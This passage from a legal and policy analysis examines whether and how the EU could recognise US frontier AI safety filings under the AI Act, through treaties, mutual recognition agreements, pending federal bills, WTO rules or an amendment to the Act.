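The EU's lawmakers can lower the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which the Commission cannot do. A treaty with the United States or an amendment to the AI Act could treat a developer that files certain documents in the United States as having met certain European duties. Deemed compliance of this kind would be the strongest form of recognition. Either route needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. A treaty also needs the US government's agreement, and the United States still has no federal frontier safety law for the EU to recognise.

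### How the EU makes a binding agreement

An agreement on the terms on which American companies may sell AI models in Europe would probably count as trade policy. Only the EU can make trade policy, which Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs. Even if the agreement did not count as trade policy, the EU has exclusive power over agreements that may affect its common rules, and recognition of US safety reports would directly affect the AI Act. The member states' parliaments would therefore probably not have to ratify the agreement.

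Article 218 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and can set directives for the negotiators.
2. The Commission negotiates, consulting a committee of member-state officials and keeping the Parliament informed.
3. The Council authorises the signature.
4. The Parliament accepts or rejects the text but cannot amend it.
5. The Council concludes the agreement, normally by a qualified majority (at least 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population).

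The Parliament can block an EU–US agreement. In 2010 it rejected one that gave US authorities access to European bank-transfer data, and the two sides had to negotiate a new one.

Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes international agreements that the EU concludes binding on its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice ranks such agreements above ordinary EU legislation. If an agreement provided that a US incident report satisfied the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, the AI Office would have to accept the report, even without an amendment to the Act.

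A developer might still be unable to enforce that promise. Companies can rely on a treaty in court only if its terms are precise and unconditional and the nature of the agreement allows it. The EU often rules this out in its trade deals, including the one with Canada. To give developers certainty, negotiators would have to permit such claims, or the legislature would also have to write the rule into the Act.

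The agreement would also have to respect the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Before voting on a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, the Parliament asked the Court for its opinion. In 2017 the Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement because parts of it violated the Charter. An AI agreement that excused American developers from assessing risks to fundamental rights would likely prompt a similar request.

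### Why the Commission cannot sign alone

In September 1991 the Commission and the US government signed an agreement to notify each other of competition cases, exchange information and coordinate their investigations. France challenged it, and in 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act of concluding the agreement (*France v Commission*, C-327/91). The Commission argued that it had only made an administrative arrangement in a field where it already enforced the law. The Court replied that the agreement bound the Community internationally, and that the Commission's power to enforce competition rules within the Community did not allow it to conclude treaties about them. The Council and the Commission approved the agreement together in 1995.

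The AI Office is in much the same position as the competition officials were. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, but that power does not allow it to promise the US government that it will accept American reports.

A second case, also called *France v Commission* (C-233/02), left room for a non-binding arrangement. In 2002 the Commission had agreed guidelines with US officials on consulting each other while drafting technical regulations. The Court dismissed France's challenge in 2004 because the parties had not intended the guidelines to be legally binding. But it added that the Commission does not have the power to adopt a text just because the text is non-binding. In 2016 the Court annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland without the Council's approval, so even a non-binding text can need the member states' consent.

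Within those limits, the AI Office could work with an American agency on a shared glossary, a common incident form or a table matching sections of US frameworks to the Code of Practice, which would save developers some drafting. The AI Office could still reject any document written in the common format. An agreement that removed that power would have to follow the procedure in Article 218.

### Article 39 and the 1998 agreement

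Article 39 is the AI Act's only provision that lets foreign bodies carry out its official assessments. If the EU has an agreement with their country, these bodies may do the work of "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The foreign bodies must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under Recital 127, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

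Neither text helps the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Chapter V, the provider assesses its own model and answers to the AI Office. The chapter does not require an outside body to certify anything, so an American laboratory authorised under Article 39 would have no Chapter V certificate to issue.

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. For most of these products, designated bodies on the exporting side can test against the importing side's rules. An American laboratory can check a radio against European law, for example, so the manufacturer doesn't need a European laboratory but still has to build the radio to European requirements. A new annex on AI with the same design would let an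 American evaluator test a model against Article 55, but complying with SB 53 would still not count as complying with Article 55.

The annex on medicines is closer to what developers want, because it concerns government inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration and European inspectors now rely on each other's factory inspections. But they had to assess each other's competence first, and the FDA did not finish assessing every member state's inspectorate for human medicines until July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed. The EU suspended the annex on electrical safety.

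Deemed compliance does exist for some ship equipment. Under a separate 2004 EU–US agreement, products such as compasses and echo sounders that meet one side's requirements can be sold in the other's market without a second approval. This works because both sides base their rules on International Maritime Organization conventions, and the agreement covers only products whose requirements are equivalent. Frontier AI has no such convention, and the EU and California do not agree on which risks a developer must assess.

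### Who could sign for California?

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Article 216 TFEU provides for EU agreements with non-EU countries and international organisations, and California is neither. The EU would therefore have to make any treaty recognising SB 53 with the federal government, which has been trying to get rid of state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

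American insurance law shows that state regulation need not rule out an agreement. The states regulate insurers, but Congress has authorised the federal government to negotiate certain insurance agreements and, if necessary, override conflicting state rules. The EU and the United States signed one in 2017. Under it, the EU agreed not to apply some of its group-wide supervision to American insurers' worldwide operations, and the states had five years to relax their collateral requirements for European reinsurers. The federal government could sign a similar agreement on AI while the states continued to enforce their own laws, but Congress would first have to pass a similar statute for AI.

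Carbon trading offers a looser arrangement. California and Québec have linked their markets since 2014, so companies in each can use emission allowances issued by the other. The first Trump administration sued to end the link and lost in federal district court in 2020. The EU's emissions-trading directive lets the EU recognize allowances from "sub-federal or regional entities", which would include a US state. The AI Act has no comparable wording. Adding it would let the EU deal with California directly, though anything close to a binding treaty would raise the constitutional problem again.

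### Three federal proposals

Three federal proposals could give the EU a national counterpart, but Congress has not enacted any of them. Two come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The third is a Senate proposal known only from press reports.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What would help recognition | Main obstacle |
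|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft from June | National reports, six-monthly outside audits, cooperation on standards | Overrides state laws for only three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, in committee | Federal minimum requirements, incident rules closer to the EU's | Nothing on foreign regulators |
| Senate proposal | Talks stalled in September, no public text | A duty to prevent harm, not just to report | No agreed bill |

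#### The Great American AI Act

The 269-page draft takes most of its frontier rules from state laws. As in California, large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, which would bring it closer to the EU's idea of systemic risk.

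It is also the only one of the three with known provisions on international cooperation. Its text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with foreign counterparts on "global interoperability" in testing and standards. A separate section covers international coalitions to align standards. These provisions could lead to the shared test methods that a later treaty would need, but they would not let American officials accept European filings.

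The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed California's law on training-data summaries among the laws the draft would override. Developers would then no longer have to produce the one California document that could help them with the EU's training-content summary. The three-year limit would also trouble the EU as a treaty partner, since states could resume regulating soon after it had finished assessing the federal system.

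#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would replace differing state rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill was referred to two House committees that day.

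The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the EU much more to recognise than California's SB 53 does. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. A developer could no longer rely entirely on a standard it had chosen itself. SB 53 allows this, which is its main weakness as evidence of compliance with Article 55.

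Its list of incidents would also close two of the gaps between California and the EU. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyber weapons, so it would cover some attacks that people direct. Developers that redacted a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

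A licensed "independent verification organization" would also have to judge, at least every six months, whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The review would be a stronger test than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company followed the statute and its own framework. The resulting reports would be excellent evidence for the AI Office.

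But under the bill, mitigation is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass while still posing a risk that European officials would want its developer to reduce further. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so models above the EU's threshold but below the bill's would remain outside the American system. This bill, too, leaves out copyright, training-data summaries and large-scale manipulation.

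Maximum penalties would be closer to the EU's. A violation could cost up to $1 million for each day it continued, or $365 million over a year, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. That would make it easier for the Commission to argue that American enforcement is effective.

Sharing the confidential filings would be harder. The bill would limit access to incident reports and internal risk summaries to officials with a specific need to know, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes no similar option for foreign regulators. It also describes a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An EU–US agreement could usefully require each side to tell the other when it suspends a model, whether or not they recognise each other's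 reports.

According to the same summary, the bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that they would survive. Large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. If the state duties ended immediately, there could be a year without the main document that Europe might recognise. One endorser quoted by Capitol Releases asks Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

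#### The Senate talks

The Senate proposal would come closest to Article 55 because it would regulate what companies do. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. A company could probably send much of that proof to the AI Office, which asks for the same kind of material.

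By late September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

#### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act could return quickly because three of its six sponsors are Democrats, but its clause overriding state laws may be harder to pass in a Democratic House. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the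 override in the June draft would be a "generational mistake".

President Trump can also veto a bill until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A federal counterpart before then will almost certainly need his support or at least his indifference. If a law like the FRONTIER Act passed in summer 2027, developers would publish their first frameworks under it in 2028, and the Commission would want to see how officials enforced the law before calling it equivalent.

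For now, the federal executive offers only voluntary programmes. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a June 2026 executive order under which some developers can share models with the government for security testing before release. A developer could send the results to the AI Office as evidence if the terms of the test allow it. But a treaty cannot treat a programme that companies may leave at any time as equivalent to a legal duty.

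### Could other countries demand the same deal?

Any recognition of American reports would have to respect the EU's World Trade Organization obligations, which encourage recognition but do not require it. Under Article 2.7 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' technical regulations as equivalent, if they are satisfied that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own. Article 6 takes a similar approach to the results of foreign conformity assessments. The EU could consider California's rules, conclude that they do not achieve the aims of Article 55 of the AI Act, and still comply with both provisions. The provisions may not apply to online models at all.

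The General Agreement on Trade in Services matters more once the EU has decided to recognise another country's requirements. Its Article VII lets a government recognise foreign requirements for authorising, licensing or certifying service suppliers, either by agreement or on its own. If it does so by agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable one. If it acts alone, it must let them show that their requirements deserve recognition too. It also must not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

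South Korea would be an obvious candidate to ask for the same recognition. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Japan, Britain or China could ask too. The EU wouldn't have to accept their rules, but it would need to judge them by the same test it had applied to the American rules and explain any refusal.

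Chapter V does not license or certify model providers, so a lawyer could argue that Article VII does not apply. That would not help the EU much, because the general most-favoured-nation rule in Article II would then apply directly, requiring a government to treat like services from all WTO members equally well. Broad trade agreements that liberalise services across most sectors are exempt, but a deal on AI reports alone would be far too narrow to qualify.

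The safest design would be a published test that any country can try to meet. A clause covering only American reports would be easier to promote as part of a deal with Washington, but much more vulnerable to challenge.

### What Brussels and Washington want

The most recent general EU–US trade deal, the joint statement of 21 August 2025, had little to do with AI safety and does not mention the AI Act. The two sides said that they intended to recognise each other's car standards and promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it gives the AI Office no new power. But the passage on cars shows that the Commission will discuss recognition even for products on which European and American safety rules differ greatly.

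The EU and the US moved further apart on AI in 2026. Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, but acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because of its effect on innovation (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). President Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The EU also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

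After the midterms, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described Congress as a possible partner for talks on worldwide AI rules but expected progress to be slow, according to Uuk. Virkkunen is pursuing such talks through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Brussels wants the talks to produce common safety rules, while American developers mostly want fewer European rules. A recognition agreement would have to give each side some of what it wants.

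#### The argument for cooperation

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the EU should simplify its rules and work more closely with the US government. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold, seven are American and one is European. American companies therefore pay most of the compliance costs, while Chinese companies have little business in Europe and can spend their money on research.

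The market-share figures give American companies a fair reason to care about duplication, but they don't show that the Act treats those companies unfairly, because a European developer with the same model has the same duties. Nagrath also cites fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but that maximum applies to prohibited uses of AI. The maximum for general-purpose models is 3%. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, 7% would be about $19.7 billion and 3% about $8.5 billion. Even the lower figure is nearly two-thirds of the $13 billion a year that Nagrath gives for Microsoft's AI business, so the complaint that fines are large compared with AI revenue still holds.

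Europe could benefit too. Uuk cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit. If American officials had already checked a developer's biological-weapons tests and could share their findings, the unit could spend more time on manipulation or on developers that US officials do not cover. This benefit depends on competent officials exchanging unredacted information, which SB 53 does not provide for. It allows California to pass incident reports to the state's legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators.

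#### The argument for full enforcement

Three research and advocacy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have instead called for stronger enforcement in an open letter to the European Council, which Uuk summarises. The letter asks the Commission to follow up its requests for information with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. It cites incidents this year in which AI systems attacked European computers, and new models' ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

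They also object that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is a serious objection to recognising California's reports, which also rely on developers' own statements. It is weaker against an agreement that included the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and gave the AI Office their full reports. The letter supports an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada proposed, so its signatories do not oppose cooperation as such.

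I find the enforcement side more convincing on timing, since the AI Office has never yet completed a case under Chapter V.

Until it has, nobody knows what Article 55 requires in practice, so the Commission can hardly judge whether another country's rules achieve the same thing.

### OpenAI's proposal to California

A US state can recognize compliance with EU rules without a treaty, because it decides what satisfies its own law. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

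The proposal had some logic, because the Code covers more risks than SB 53 and calls for far more detail about each model. A company that follows the Code has therefore usually done the testing that California asks companies to report. OpenAI had already said it would sign the Code, so the proposal would have spared it a second set of duties.

But California would have lost much of SB 53's purpose. The state wants the public to see the frameworks and reports, while the Code's main documents go to the AI Office in confidence. California's officials would also have had no right to see the European filings. Signing the Code is a weak condition too, since a company can sign it, follow it badly and leave enforcement to the EU.

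The legislature did not adopt the idea. The closest later proposal is Illinois's pending bill SB 3444, which would accept a commitment to the EU's safety requirements as a condition for limited liability.

A better version would require the developer to comply with the Code, publish a summary in California and give the state a copy of its Model Report. This would do little to reduce a company's European work, but it could help politically, because the Parliament might well insist on the kind of reciprocity that MiFIR requires.

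### When the EU could amend the Act

An amendment would not require the EU to find a treaty partner. The Commission would propose it, and the Parliament and Council would have to agree on the text, as they did for the Digital Omnibus.

Article 112 gives the Commission two occasions to consider an amendment. By 2 August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by 2 August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole, with a proposal for amendments where appropriate. The article doesn't list foreign rules as a subject for either review, but the Commission could still cover them. By August 2029 it would have more than three years of California reports to examine, and perhaps the first audits from Illinois.

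The Commission can also propose an amendment at any time. It proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council signed the final text less than eight months later. They moved quickly because the high-risk rules were about to apply. An amendment to recognise US reports would have no such deadline, so it would probably take longer.

### What a recognition clause would need

Drafters could model an equivalence clause for frontier AI on those in EU data-protection and financial law, but they would have to settle several points specific to frontier AI.

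The first is the test. SB 53 would fail a test of equivalent effect on model evaluation, but a test applied to the report itself would be easier to meet. A report could count under the clause if it contained the information the AI Office needs for a particular duty, if its author were legally liable for false statements, and if the evaluation behind it were state of the art. The developer would then get credit for good work that local law did not require. The AI Office would still have to read each report, so this version would save less time than a decision about a whole country.

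The clause would be easier to defend if its scope were narrow. Incident reporting is the best candidate, since the facts of an incident are the same in the US and the EU. The clause could accept a US report as the first EU report if it arrived by the EU deadline and included an annex on European victims and corrective measures. The clause might later cover biological-weapons assessments. It should not cover copyright policies, training-content summaries or information for companies that build on a model.

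The clause should also be open to every provider that files the document, wherever the provider is based. If only American companies could use it, a French developer would have to follow the full European procedure at home while its American competitors used a shorter one. A French company that offered a large enough model in the United States might have to write the same American reports and should get the same credit for them.

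Access to confidential material needs an explicit rule. The simplest would be to recognize a report only if the developer sends the unredacted version directly to the AI Office. This would avoid changing American secrecy rules, but the AI Office would have to trust that it had received the same document as the American authority. The regulators could check this by exchanging information. Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements. American law would also have to let the American authority share such information with the Commission.

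Finally, the clause would need rules for ending recognition, because California could weaken SB 53 or Congress could override it. Recognition should end automatically if the legal duty behind a report disappears, and the Commission should be able to suspend it quickly if American authorities stop enforcing that duty. Developers would then need time, perhaps six months, to prepare European documents instead. The AI Office should keep its powers to request information and evaluate the model throughout, so that a recognised report never prevents it from investigating a dangerous model.

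### The risk of reopening the Act

A proposal for such a clause would go to a Parliament where some members want the Commission to be stricter. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of von der Leyen, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like, and other members have proposed adding liability rules, according to Uuk. Once the Commission opened Chapter V for amendment, these members could ask for tougher duties, while member states worried about competitiveness could ask for weaker ones.

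American developers might therefore end up with a recognition clause and a longer list of duties that it does not cover. A company that already uses most of the same test records in its American and European files may prefer that the Act not be amended. Smaller developers would gain less from recognition than they might think, because their California reports contain almost nothing about safety that the EU could recognise.
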